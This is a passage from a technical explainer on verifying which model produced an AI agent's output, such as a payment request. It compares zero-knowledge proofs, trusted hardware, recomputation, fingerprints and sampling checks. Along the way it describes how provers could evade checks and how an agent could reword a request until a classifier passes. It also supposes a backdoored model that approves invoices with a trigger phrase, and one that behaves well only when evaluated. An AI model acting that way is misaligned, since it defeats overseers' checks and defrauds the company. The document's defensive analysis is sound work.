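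The server's false claim goes undetected only if the checker randomly picks a value at which a false polynomial equals the true one. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values, so over two rounds the server's chance of escaping detection is at most 4 divided by the number of values the checker can choose from. In Sable, that number is about 2¹²⁴ for these steps.

With four terms, the protocol takes more work than adding them. It saves work on longer sums because each round removes one bit from the terms' numbering, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

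One sumcheck can cover a whole matrix product C = AB. The checker extends the tables to formulas in the same way, marked below with a tilde, and picks a random row *r* and a random column *s*, which need not be real rows and columns. The claim becomes

C̃(r, s) = Σₖ Ã(r, k) × B̃(k, s)

If the server got any entry of C wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ at a random point. The sumcheck then reduces the sum to one value of Ã and one of B̃. If B holds weights, the server shows that the value of B̃ matches the weight commitment. If A was computed in an earlier step, the value of Ã becomes the next claim to prove. The proof works backward this way from the output to the prompt, which the checker knows.

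### Lookup tables for the curves

An exponential is awkward to express with sums and products. A simpler method is to publish a table with the correctly rounded output for every possible input, and have the server prove that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

Suppose the table contains only the values 2, 5 and 7, and the server used 5, 5 and 2. It states how often it used each entry, and both sides of this equation are then the same function of Z:

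1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) = 1/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 7)

If the server had used a 6, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 6), and no set of counts on the right could produce that term. The checker compares the two sides at a random Z, which the server learns only after committing to its values and counts. For input-output pairs, each pair is first combined into one number using a random multiplier.

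Modular arithmetic also lets a server hide a false lookup by repeating it. If the server looked up the false value 6 exactly *p* times, the terms would add up to p/(Z − 6), which is zero modulo *p*, so the equation would not reveal the fraud. Sable makes enough lookups for this to be possible, about 108 billion for 4,096 tokens, or roughly fifty times *p*. Solberg therefore splits them into 103 batches, each with fewer than *p* lookups.

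### Removing the conversation

So far, the checker has had to send random numbers while the server produces its proof. That would be inconvenient for the company's gate, and it would leave the bank or an auditor with nothing to check later.

The standard remedy is to compute each "random" number by hashing everything the server has sent so far. The server can't choose a polynomial to fit the number, because changing the polynomial changes the number. Anyone can recompute the hashes, so the proof can be saved as a file and checked later.

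However, a server can now try many messages in private and keep the one that leads to lucky challenges, so the error probability has to be small enough that even a huge number of attempts would almost certainly fail. Solberg puts it at 2⁻¹⁰³, part of which comes from a puzzle that requires a lot of computation for each attempt. At that probability, even 2⁶⁰ attempts would have at most a 2⁻⁴³ chance of producing a success, or about one in nine trillion.

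### From zkLLM to whole replies

Progress since 2024 has been very fast. That year, zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 graphics processor to prove a run of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 on 2,048 tokens without revealing the weights, after a one-time preparation of 986 seconds. However, in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described proofs of this type as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and cited zkLLM as the state of the art.

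*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, works on a much smaller scale. According to Solberg, the system proves GPT-2 inference (124 million parameters) in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor without a graphics card. It is meant to catch providers who substitute smaller models, while keeping the parameters private.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepProve* that *zkGPT* only partially implements a proof for a single token and that zkLLM covers only components of the model. Solberg, however, credits zkLLM with proving models of up to 13 billion parameters. Both criticise competitors, but their disagreement shows that "proves inference" can mean quite different things.

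A proof of one token is nearly useless to the company, because the server could prove the first token of the tool call and then make up the account number. *DeepProve* covers every token of a reply. Once the reply exists, the server can feed the prompt and the reply through the model in one pass and check that each token follows from the text before it, without repeating the generation step by step. Gailly and colleagues report proving about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over many machines raised the throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute. According to the *DeepProve* documentation, the proofs end with the choice of the highest-scoring token, so they don't cover random sampling.

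Sable also proves a whole reply, including the random sampling and the stopping rule. If the proof didn't cover the stopping rule, any beginning of a valid reply would also pass. For example, a server could cut off a reply before the sentence "but please confirm the new account by telephone first".

On one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, Sable proved the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. Proving four sequences of that length in one proof took 253 seconds, and proving a single sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. The 4,096-token proof is 134.8 MiB long and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. These times exclude about 24 minutes of compiling, which is done once for each type of machine.

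Every Sable proof exposes some of the encoded weights, so the system isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the entire model. Sable therefore suits open models and auditors, but a provider that used it for a secret model would gradually reveal that model.

Anthropic released FlashProve in the same month. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses only about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve hides the model's weights but, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), not its architecture. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes, and one preparation covers about 16 million requests. A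 proof is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

FlashProve's reported speed of about 110 tokens per second comes from processing 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together in 223 seconds. By default, the proof for each request checks only the one token that follows those 1,024. A company waiting for one payment is more interested in the time for a single request, which *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method that shares its name with the model, gives as 58.8 seconds on an H100.

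FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that this setting made no measurable difference to speed. Its test is looser than checking that each token was the highest-scoring one. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that has been cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

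| System | Model and hardware | Proving time | What the proof covers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 16-core processor | 21.8 s | One token | Hidden |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | Whole reply, highest-scoring tokens | Zero-knowledge proof |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 | 58.8 s for one request of 1,024 tokens | One token, or a whole reply on a looser test | Hidden |
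| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Whole reply, with sampling and stopping rule | Exposed over many proofs |

Relative to ordinary inference, the proving times of Sable and FlashProve are more similar than their headline figures suggest. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference in Sable's own integer software. Against a standard fast engine running an 8-bit version of the model, the factor is about 90. Help Net Security gives 72 to 94 for FlashProve, measured against another standard engine. Both are large improvements on a factor of thousands, although part of the gain since zkLLM comes from newer graphics processors.

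Other companies have announced similar speeds with less evidence than there is for Sable and FlashProve, whose code is public. Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* found that, as of 12 August, nobody outside the company could re-run its benchmarks or examine the design, because Attestable had not said which proof system it uses.

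### The integer model is a different model

Sable's proof covers only the integer surrogate, not the original Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg compared the two on the same Wikipedia passages and found that they ranked the same token highest at 86.3 percent of positions. An ordinary 8-bit version of the model agreed with the original at 95.5 percent. The surrogate's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 8.3 percent higher than the original's, while the 8-bit version's was 0.7 percent higher.

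The loss is much smaller on tasks with a right answer. The surrogate scored 81.8 percent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2 percent for the original, and 88.0 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6 percent. These scores are probably a better guide to the invoice, because there is only one correct way to copy an account number, while ordinary prose usually allows several reasonable next words.

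But average scores can hide changes in behaviour. When Solberg converted another model, Qwen3-32B, its mathematics score fell only slightly, from 93.9 to 92.2 percent. Yet 527 of its 1,319 answers now began in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original, though nobody had asked for that change.

Storing the queries and keys, two of the intermediate quantities, with 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37 percent of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg estimates that proving this version would take 30 percent longer at 4,096 tokens and 68 percent longer at 16,384. The other changes Solberg tried on that model made little difference, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

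FlashProve has the same problem. Its surrogate disagreed with the 16-bit model's highest-scoring token at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. These differences accumulate over a reply. If 7 percent of positions differed independently, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than once in a thousand times. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the surrogate at every position.

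A provider can therefore serve the surrogate itself, or serve the ordinary model and rely on a looser check. Serving the surrogate need not be slow. Sable's engine generates text about as fast as an 8-bit model when handling one request, and at 79 percent of that model's speed when handling 32. The looser check lets the provider keep its usual software, but the provider could then cheat by substituting a cheaper model, which will often choose tokens that the expensive one also ranks highly.

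In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that a surrogate is a model "invented for the proof", and proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation instead. The objection is fair if the company evaluated the original model and then receives proofs about the surrogate, because its permission applies to a model that isn't running. The objection is much weaker if the company evaluates the surrogate, because it has then tested exactly the function that the proof covers, though the surrogate is a slightly worse model.

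### Using the proof at the gate

When the proposal to pay 48,000 euros arrives with a proof, the gate checks the proof against the approved model's commitment. It must also check that the tool call in the proven output has the same action digest as the payment it is about to release.

The gate must also confirm that the company's own software built the prompt from this invoice and this order. Otherwise, anyone who can send requests to the approved model could write "repeat the following tool call exactly", followed by a payment to his own account. The model would probably comply, and the server could produce a valid proof. Sable requires the checker to have the full text of the prompt, including any instructions that the provider adds in front. If a provider keeps its instructions secret, the company can't use this check.

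An agent also usually calls the model several times for one invoice. It may first read the letter, then fetch the order, and then write the payment. A proof of the last call shows that the model produced the payment from the text the agent had collected, but not that this text is genuine. The gate also needs proofs of the earlier calls, and it should fetch the tool results itself instead of copying them from the agent's record.

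Sable takes about two minutes to prove and check 4,096 tokens, plus the time to send the file. This delay is acceptable for an invoice because the supplier will not notice it. FlashProve accepts only 1,024 tokens, which may not be enough for an invoice, an order and the company's instructions.

A provider can also refuse to produce a proof. Sable's integer function has no defined result if certain intermediate values grow too large, and the honest prover then stops. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, although someone who knows the weights could search for one. With an open model, the company can run the function itself to check a provider's claim that the values grew too large. A fail-closed gate holds the payment when there is no proof, so a provider can block a payment by withholding the proof.

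The gate's checking program must also be correct. Anthropic's team used Lean, as Agenra does, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, and wrote a slow checker in the same language. The fast checker for daily use is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, though the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security adds that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Solberg altered each message of a proof for a small model in turn, and the checker rejected every altered version. This is sensible testing, but Sable has no machine-checked proof of its protocol yet.

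A company that rents a commercial model cannot yet do any of this. FlashProve is an unmaintained research prototype, and Anthropic has not announced plans to connect it to its Claude services. Infobae also reports that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left to future work.

### Proving the checker instead

Many providers already run a second, much smaller model to classify outputs as safe or unsafe. The server could prove that this classifier examined the proposed payment and returned "safe", without proving the large model's run.

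Proving a small classifier could take much less time than proving a large model. Proving time grows roughly with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and a classifier of GPT-2's size has about 260 times fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-32B. If time shrank in proportion, Sable's 92.5 seconds would become about a third of a second. Fixed overhead makes that unrealistic, but *zkGPT* needed 21.8 seconds without a graphics card, which is encouraging. A classifier also gives a single verdict, so small numerical differences can't build up over a long reply. The company can test the integer version of the classifier directly and use the results to choose its threshold.

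Little has been published on this option. The first version of *FlashProve-Next* excludes outputs from external classifiers, but Song notes that a separate commitment could cover them.

The proof is useful only if the classifier runs somewhere the company doesn't control. If the company can get the classifier's weights, it should run the classifier in its own gate instead. A provider might refuse to share the weights because an attacker could use them to search for harmful requests that the classifier would pass. In that case, a zero-knowledge proof lets the company rely on the verdict without seeing the weights.

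As with proofs about written rules, the statement must include the action digest, and the proof must show that it is the digest of the text the classifier processed.

Even so, the proof contains no evidence of who or what wrote the payment request. The same text would get the same result whether it came from the approved model, a cheaper one or a fraudster. The proof shows only that the request satisfies the written rule, which here is that the classifier must approve it. This method therefore can't enforce a permission that belongs to one evaluated model.

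An agent or a dishonest server could also reword the justification for a payment until the classifier accepted it, then submit only the successful version with its proof. The company could reduce this risk by giving the classifier the structured payment data without the agent's explanation. It could also require the server to commit to each request before running the classifier, and have the gate count the failures.

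The classifier may also be wrong, as Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent sometimes was, and the proof is just as valid when the verdict is wrong. For the supplier's invoice, the classifier has the same documents as the large model and can't call the supplier to check, so it is no better able to determine who owns the new account.

### Where an output came from

A valid proof of inference shows which model produced an output, and from what input. If the company discovers three weeks later that it paid a fraudster, an investigator can use the proof to confirm that the approved model proposed this account after reading this letter. The company can then withdraw the model's permission or change the instructions without wondering whether the provider swapped in a different model.

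But the proof is not evidence that the payment was correct, since every equation also holds when the approved model relies on a forged letter. Song likewise says that *FlashProve-Next* does not protect against false information from outside tools or a model deliberately cutting its own reasoning short.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the model is safe. Suppose that, before the provider published its commitment, someone trained the model to approve any invoice containing a certain phrase. The commitment would then be to the altered weights, and every later proof would be genuine. The same is true of a model that has harmful aims but behaves well whenever someone is evaluating it. The company's tests on old invoices are the only evidence here that the model should have its permission. If those tests missed the phrase, the gate will receive a valid proof each time the phrase triggers an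 approval.

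## Cheaper evidence: trusted hardware, recomputation and sampling

With Sable, a proof of one model call takes about two minutes to produce and check, and it covers an integer version of the model instead of the version providers normally serve. The company may accept weaker evidence that the approved model proposed the 48,000 euro payment. A chip can sign a statement about the software it is running, someone else can repeat the computation, or the gate can check a few random parts of it. These methods take less computation because the company trusts somebody or accepts some chance of missing an error.

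### From the chip maker's key to a signed output

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's software. People already rely on such hardware where money is at stake. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing is used in building nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, a large blockchain.

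In a typical design, attestation takes four steps:

1. The chip maker signs a certificate for a secret key inside each chip. Anyone can check the certificate with the maker's public key.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hash with the previous result: mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(softwareᵢ)). The last value is the measurement, and it changes if anyone alters a piece of software or the order in which the pieces load.
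3. The company sends a fresh random number to prevent replay, and the chip signs it together with the measurement.
4. The company checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The comparison in step 4 is useful only if someone has read the software and published its hash. Otherwise, the company learns only that the machine is still running the same unread program.

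To cover a single payment, the measured program can also create its own signing key pair, have the chip include the public key in the signed statement, and load only weights that match the approved model's commitment. It then signs each output together with a hash of the prompt. The gate only has to check signatures, and the model can run in its usual floating-point arithmetic, without an integer surrogate.

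In return, the company has to trust the chip maker, which according to Song means trusting its root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through signals such as timing). The method also works only on chips that support it, which according to Song excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some attestation schemes, and chip makers have generally replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. That doesn't help the company much, because the provider it wants to check often has physical access to the machines.

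### Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design for keeping customers' data and the model's weights encrypted except while the hardware is using them. Anthropic described the design in a report with the security company Pattern Labs.

Most of the inference server is untrusted. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts the data, passes it to the accelerator (the chip that runs the model) and encrypts the results. It accepts only programs signed by a build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. The rest of the server can then change often without affecting the guarantee. A security chip measures each stage of the loader's start-up, and a keyserver releases the decryption keys only after checking those measurements.

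The keyserver works much like the company's gate, but withholds a decryption key instead of a bank credential. Anthropic also mentions that the loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model.

When Anthropic published the design in June 2025, methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not well established, so Anthropic relied on its computing providers to protect the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. Whoever runs the keyserver controls which software counts as trusted, so a customer who doubts Anthropic gains little from the design if Anthropic runs the keyserver. Anthropic was exploring keyservers run by other parties, which would help, but it described the whole design as an early sketch.

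The slowdown from using a TEE depends heavily on whether the protected environment includes the GPU. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model entirely inside a TEE, which took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8. Their TEE ran on an ordinary processor, which they estimate is 1.5 to 2 times slower inside a TEE than outside it, so most of the 31-fold slowdown probably came from giving up the GPU. A confidential GPU avoids that loss by extending the protection to the GPU itself. The 31-fold figure is a poor guide to how much a confidential GPU slows computation, but it explains why providers don't simply move large models into the older, more widely available kind of TEE. Jin and colleagues add that large language models don't fit into that kind of TEE's memory.

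### Why an honest rerun can differ

A company that doesn't want to trust a chip maker can have someone run the model again on the same invoice and compare the results. But honest runs can round numbers differently depending on the type of chip, the software version and the server's load. In mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can also affect which parts of the model process a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model that always chose the highest-scoring token produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input.

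If the rerun produces a different payment request, the company can't tell straight away whether the provider cheated or the two runs rounded numbers differently. The company can either remove the rounding differences or allow for them.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that removes differences in rounding between machines. It fixes the type of graphics processor, the driver and the software, and replaces the routines for matrix products with ones that always add numbers in the same order. The sums still contain rounding errors, but they are the same on every machine that runs the computation correctly, so a checker only needs to compare two strings of bytes.

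In the company's own tests, two H100 machines processed 1,000 prompts, and the hashes of the results matched in all 10,000 runs. The new matrix routines ran at 95 to 98 percent of the speed of the standard ones. The team traced one source of variation to faulty memory and fixed it by turning on error correction.

No hashes matched between an H100 and the older A100. The hash covers the model's internal scores as well as its text, and the scores differed by only about one part in ten million, so the texts may often have been identical. Still, whoever repeats the computation needs the same type of chip as the provider.

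A company with the weights and the right chips could run the purchasing agent itself, but it needs less compute to rent the model and check it. The company doesn't have to check every request, and each rerun needs only one pass over the finished text, as in *DeepProve*. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of reruns at three to five times that of the original generation.

### Fingerprints that allow for rounding

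The other approach accepts small differences and looks for ones too large for rounding to explain. Many services choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise, so an honest provider's output is almost completely determined.

Token-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far the provider's token falls short of the token the checker would have chosen:

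δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Here t* is the provider's token, t̂ is the checker's, ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. Suppose T is 1 and the checker's totals are 5.35 for "transfer" and 5.30 for "pay". If the provider wrote "pay", δ is 0.05, which rounding might explain. But if a digit in the provider's account number has a total of 2 and the checker's digit has a total of 14, rounding is not a plausible explanation.

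Honest machines with the same seed agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens. By averaging δ over at most 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the full model from a copy with weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, rounding differences between types of graphics processor were large enough to hide a slightly raised sampling temperature.

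The tool call for the invoice may be shorter than 100 tokens, so the average δ from one call won't reliably reveal a compressed model. Missing the compressed model doesn't affect this payment if it writes the same tokens the approved model would have. A changed digit in the account number is much more serious, and the company should look for it in the largest δ instead of the average. A model copying an account number is usually close to certain about each digit, so a changed one should stand out. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large deviations also improved the detection of occasional faults in the sampling software.

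Other methods compare the model's intermediate values. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the largest values from the last hidden layer in a compact form that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the number format without error, even across different types of graphics processor. However, Karvonen and colleagues state that its single threshold fails to detect small changes such as compressed weights. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that TOPLOC detected 82.6 percent of a set of attacks that included noise in early layers and small changes to the prompt. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but the company should still not rely on TOPLOC's perfect score, because an attacker can choose changes that the original tests did not include.

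Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the intermediate values with a random matrix that both sides know, and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. It shares a more basic weakness with TOPLOC, because the fingerprints are evidence that the right model processed the text but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest provider can write the fraudster's account number into the tool call, run the approved model over the finished text and record genuine values. Token-DiFR does not have this problem because it checks the choice of each token.

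For all these methods, the checker needs the model's weights and the full prompt, and for Token-DiFR also the seed. Song objects that a customer of a closed model has none of these. The customer would have to trust an auditor with access to the weights.

### Two providers and a referee

Suppose the company sends the invoice to two providers that both have the approved model. If they return the same payment request, the gate accepts it. If they disagree, a referee can find out which provider is wrong without running the model.

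Each provider commits to a record of its whole computation, which might have a million steps. The referee first asks both for the state at step 500,000. If the two states match, the dispute must begin in the second half, and if they don't, it begins in the first. The referee then asks about the middle of that half. After about 20 rounds, the referee has narrowed the dispute to a single step where the providers agree on the input but not the output. The referee runs that step to see who is lying.

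*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol of this kind for neural networks. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism already settle disputes in a similar way. The company pays for running the model twice, and the referee does very little work.

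At least one provider must be honest, because two that collude will report the same false result and no dispute will begin. Two honest providers that rent the same faulty software might also agree on a wrong result. Honest providers with different chips could round numbers differently, and the referee would then blame one of them unfairly. The simple version of the method therefore needs bit-exact inference like EigenAI's.

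### Accepting first and checking later

Repeating every computation at least doubles some of the work, so EigenAI uses an "optimistic" design, normally repeating only disputed computations. The provider signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and output, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can challenge the result during a fixed period. If someone does, a committee reruns the model inside TEEs, which receive the decryption key only after attestation. If the committee's output differs, the provider loses a deposit.

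One honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, as Alves and colleagues emphasise, but the penalty depends on a committee vote, which that verifier could lose. For the vote, they assume that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposits are honest.

The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If a provider gains G from a false output, loses a deposit S when caught, and faces a challenge with probability π, then cheating doesn't pay on average as long as

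(1 − π)G − πS < 0

With G = 48,000 euros and S = 480,000 euros, a challenge probability above one in eleven is enough. But the provider could cheat many customers before the first challenge succeeds, which would make G much larger than one invoice.

Even if the deterrent works, the company may not get its money back. Alves and colleagues divide the lost deposit between the challenger and the verifiers, and the rest may be destroyed or go to a common treasury. Their design does not give the victim a share simply for having been harmed.

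They also write that verifiable inference is most valuable when an output triggers an irreversible action. They are right about the need for evidence, but a check after the action is least useful when the action can't be reversed. If an agent deploys a faulty program and someone successfully challenges the output the next day, the company can restore the old version. If someone successfully challenged the 48,000 euro payment a day later, that would establish that the provider had cheated, but the money might already have left the fraudster's account.

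The gate could hold the payment until the challenge period ends. An invoice is often due in thirty days, so a short delay would do no harm. However, the lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the result is correct if nobody has repeated the computation, and other people have little reason to spend money checking this company's invoices. For large payments, the company should order a rerun itself and release the money only after seeing the result. Later spot checks are good enough for purchases it can cancel.

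### Checking a random part

Sampling reduces the work further by checking only part of a computation. The provider divides the record of the computation into blocks and commits to all of them, for example with the root of a Merkle tree. The checker picks random blocks for the provider to open only after this commitment, so the provider can't prepare for them.

Suppose a share *s* of the blocks is wrong. A randomly chosen block is correct with probability 1 − s. If the checker makes *k* independent choices, all of them are correct with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the probability of finding at least one wrong block is

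1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A checker who opens 50 blocks at random has a 99.5 percent chance of finding an error if a tenth of the blocks are wrong, but only a 0.5 percent chance if one block in 10,000 is wrong. To raise that second chance to 99 percent, the checker would have to open 9,900 of the 10,000 blocks.

Someone who swaps in a cheaper model changes nearly every block, because the weights are different throughout. Redirecting one payment can be much harder to detect by random sampling, because an attacker can change a single value and compute everything after it correctly, leaving only one block inconsistent with its neighbours. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude that an attacker's best strategy against random sampling is to concentrate the changes in as few blocks as possible.

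A method from *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* has the same weakness. The customer encrypts the prompt and hides in it a few test tokens whose correct scores it already knows. The paper reports that rounding changed these scores by at most about 11 units, whereas one further step of training changed them by at least 471, so a substituted model is easy to recognise. But with 100 real tokens and three test tokens, a provider that skips the work for one token chosen at random escapes detection 97 percent of the time.

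### Three sampling systems

Anchuri and colleagues check a path through the network instead of scattered points. Each value in a neural network is a function of a weighted sum of values in the layer before. The checker picks a random value in the output and recomputes it from its inputs and the committed weights. It then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt. Scattered checks worked badly because models that disagreed usually differed only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would often pass. A path always includes the output and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

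Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for zkLLM. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test detected every model whose behaviour was very different. Anchuri and colleagues also tried and failed to forge records that would pass, including by swapping the scores of output tokens. But these experiments cover only particular attacks. The formal guarantee applies only when a provider uses a substantially different model, not when it runs the right model and then changes a digit. The opened values also reveal information about the model.

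*TensorCommitments* uses a different commitment, which treats the model's intermediate values as multi-dimensional tables and is faster to compute for such data. For Llama-2-13B, the provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97 percent of the inference time, and checking took 12 milliseconds without a graphics processor. The system detected 96 percent of attacks in tests.

The checker examines only some layers, and Baser and colleagues score the layers by how strongly a change in each tends to affect the output. If the checker always picked the highest-scoring layers, a provider that knew the scores could safely tamper with the others. They therefore mix this choice with a random one. A provider that tampers with one layer escapes with a probability of at most about

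1 − p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

where *p* is the chance that the checker selects this layer, ρ is the share of the layer's values that are wrong and *k* is the number of values checked. If the checker selects the layer one time in four, this bound is at least 75 percent, however many values it then examines.

Sampling systems that compare floating-point numbers must also allow for rounding, and an attacker can hide changes within that allowance. Jin and colleagues recompute sampled blocks inside a TEE and compare them with the provider's record. With a common 16-bit number format, changes large enough to alter the model's output were often no bigger than ordinary rounding differences. They recommend a minimum of 32 bits, which reduced rounding differences at least a thousandfold. They add that a provider would rarely have time to work out such a change while a customer waits for a reply. The provider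 would have more time when the model is processing an invoice than when it is answering a chat.

### What FlashProve-Next tolerates

Song's *FlashProve-Next* combines sampling with cryptographic proofs, so that a provider of a closed model can prove that it computed the sampled blocks correctly without revealing them to the customer. The paper states that, by default, a provider can skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass.

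The number of samples follows from the formula. Song assumes that a provider might make 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt may succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. If half the blocks are wrong, every sample halves the chance of escape, and about 104 samples are enough. Song takes 105 from each of three groups. Stricter thresholds need more samples:

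| Bad work tolerated | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Finding one wrong block in 10,000 with the same certainty would take about 720,000 random samples, so checking all 10,000 blocks would be less work.

Song based the default on common ways that providers save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong, and compressing the weights affects most of them. A provider that replaced 49 percent of the tokens would have to keep both models in memory and would save less than half the cost. This reasoning is sensible for providers that want to cut costs, but it has little bearing on an attacker who wants to steal money. In a 60-token response, the default would let an attacker replace 29 tokens, which is probably enough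 for a whole account number. Song therefore excludes small changes to output tokens from the attacks the system protects against.

The system is also still fairly slow. In a weaker mode with 153 samples, proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on one graphics processor. Sable took 92.5 seconds for a model more than fifty times larger, though on different hardware and without hiding the weights. Song's system has the advantage of letting the provider keep serving its ordinary model, and it never rejected honest work in tests on several million blocks and other operations. Song acknowledges that it is still an open question whether the faster version of the prover reveals anything about the model.

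Sampling is a good way for the company to find out over a few weeks whether its provider has switched to a cheaper model. The same formula applies to whole requests. If the provider substitutes the model in a tenth of them, thoroughly checking 50 random requests will almost certainly expose the substitution. But before the gate releases 48,000 euros, it needs a check that covers every digit of the account number, such as a full proof, an attested run, or a complete rerun by someone the company trusts.

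## What the checks cost in time, money and lost work

A company can easily check every digit of an account number before it sends 48,000 euros, but checking everything its agents do that carefully is harder. Suppose the agents propose 10,000 actions a day. Most are emails, record updates and small orders, but 100 are large or irreversible.

### One day's work

In the table, a graphics processor (GPU) costs 2.50 dollars an hour, the public rental price that Solberg uses for Sable. A reviewer is assumed to cost 40 dollars an hour and spend two minutes on each action.

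| Check | Delay per action | Cost per action | All 10,000 actions | The 100 risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check | 53 ms | Negligible | 9 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Signature | 10 ms | Negligible | 100 seconds | 1 second |
| Attested hardware | 0.9 to 1.9 s | About 0.1 cents | 2.6 to 5.2 GPU-hours, 6 to 13 dollars | 1.5 to 3 minutes, 6 to 13 cents |
| Recomputation | 1.9 s | 0.13 cents | 5.2 GPU-hours, 13 dollars | 3 minutes, 13 cents |
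| Sampled check, no proof | 0.11 s | Under 0.01 cents | 18 minutes, under 1 dollar | 11 seconds, under 1 cent |
| Sampled proof | 450 s | 31 cents | 1,250 GPU-hours, 3,100 dollars | 12.5 GPU-hours, 31 dollars |
| Full proof | 92.5 s, plus 19 s to check | 6.4 cents | 257 GPU-hours, 640 dollars | 2.6 GPU-hours, 6.40 dollars |
| Human review | 120 s | 1.33 dollars | 333 hours, 13,300 dollars | 3.3 hours, 133 dollars |

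The times for the policy check and the signature come from Uchibeke's hosted service, whose 53 milliseconds include about 10 for signing. Other gates are much faster. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.72 milliseconds for its gate, FORGE, measured from the agent's side. FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second on replayed recorded requests, so it could handle this company's daily requests in under half a second.

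The figures for recomputation and full proofs are Solberg's, for 4,096 tokens. The two sampling figures come from very different systems. The faster check is from Baser and colleagues. The slower one is from Song, whose system covers a much smaller model but also produces a cryptographic proof. The figure for attested hardware is the least reliable. It takes Solberg's 1.86 seconds of inference and applies Jin and colleagues' estimate that ordinary processors run 1.5 to 2 times slower inside a TEE. A confidential GPU may slow inference much less.

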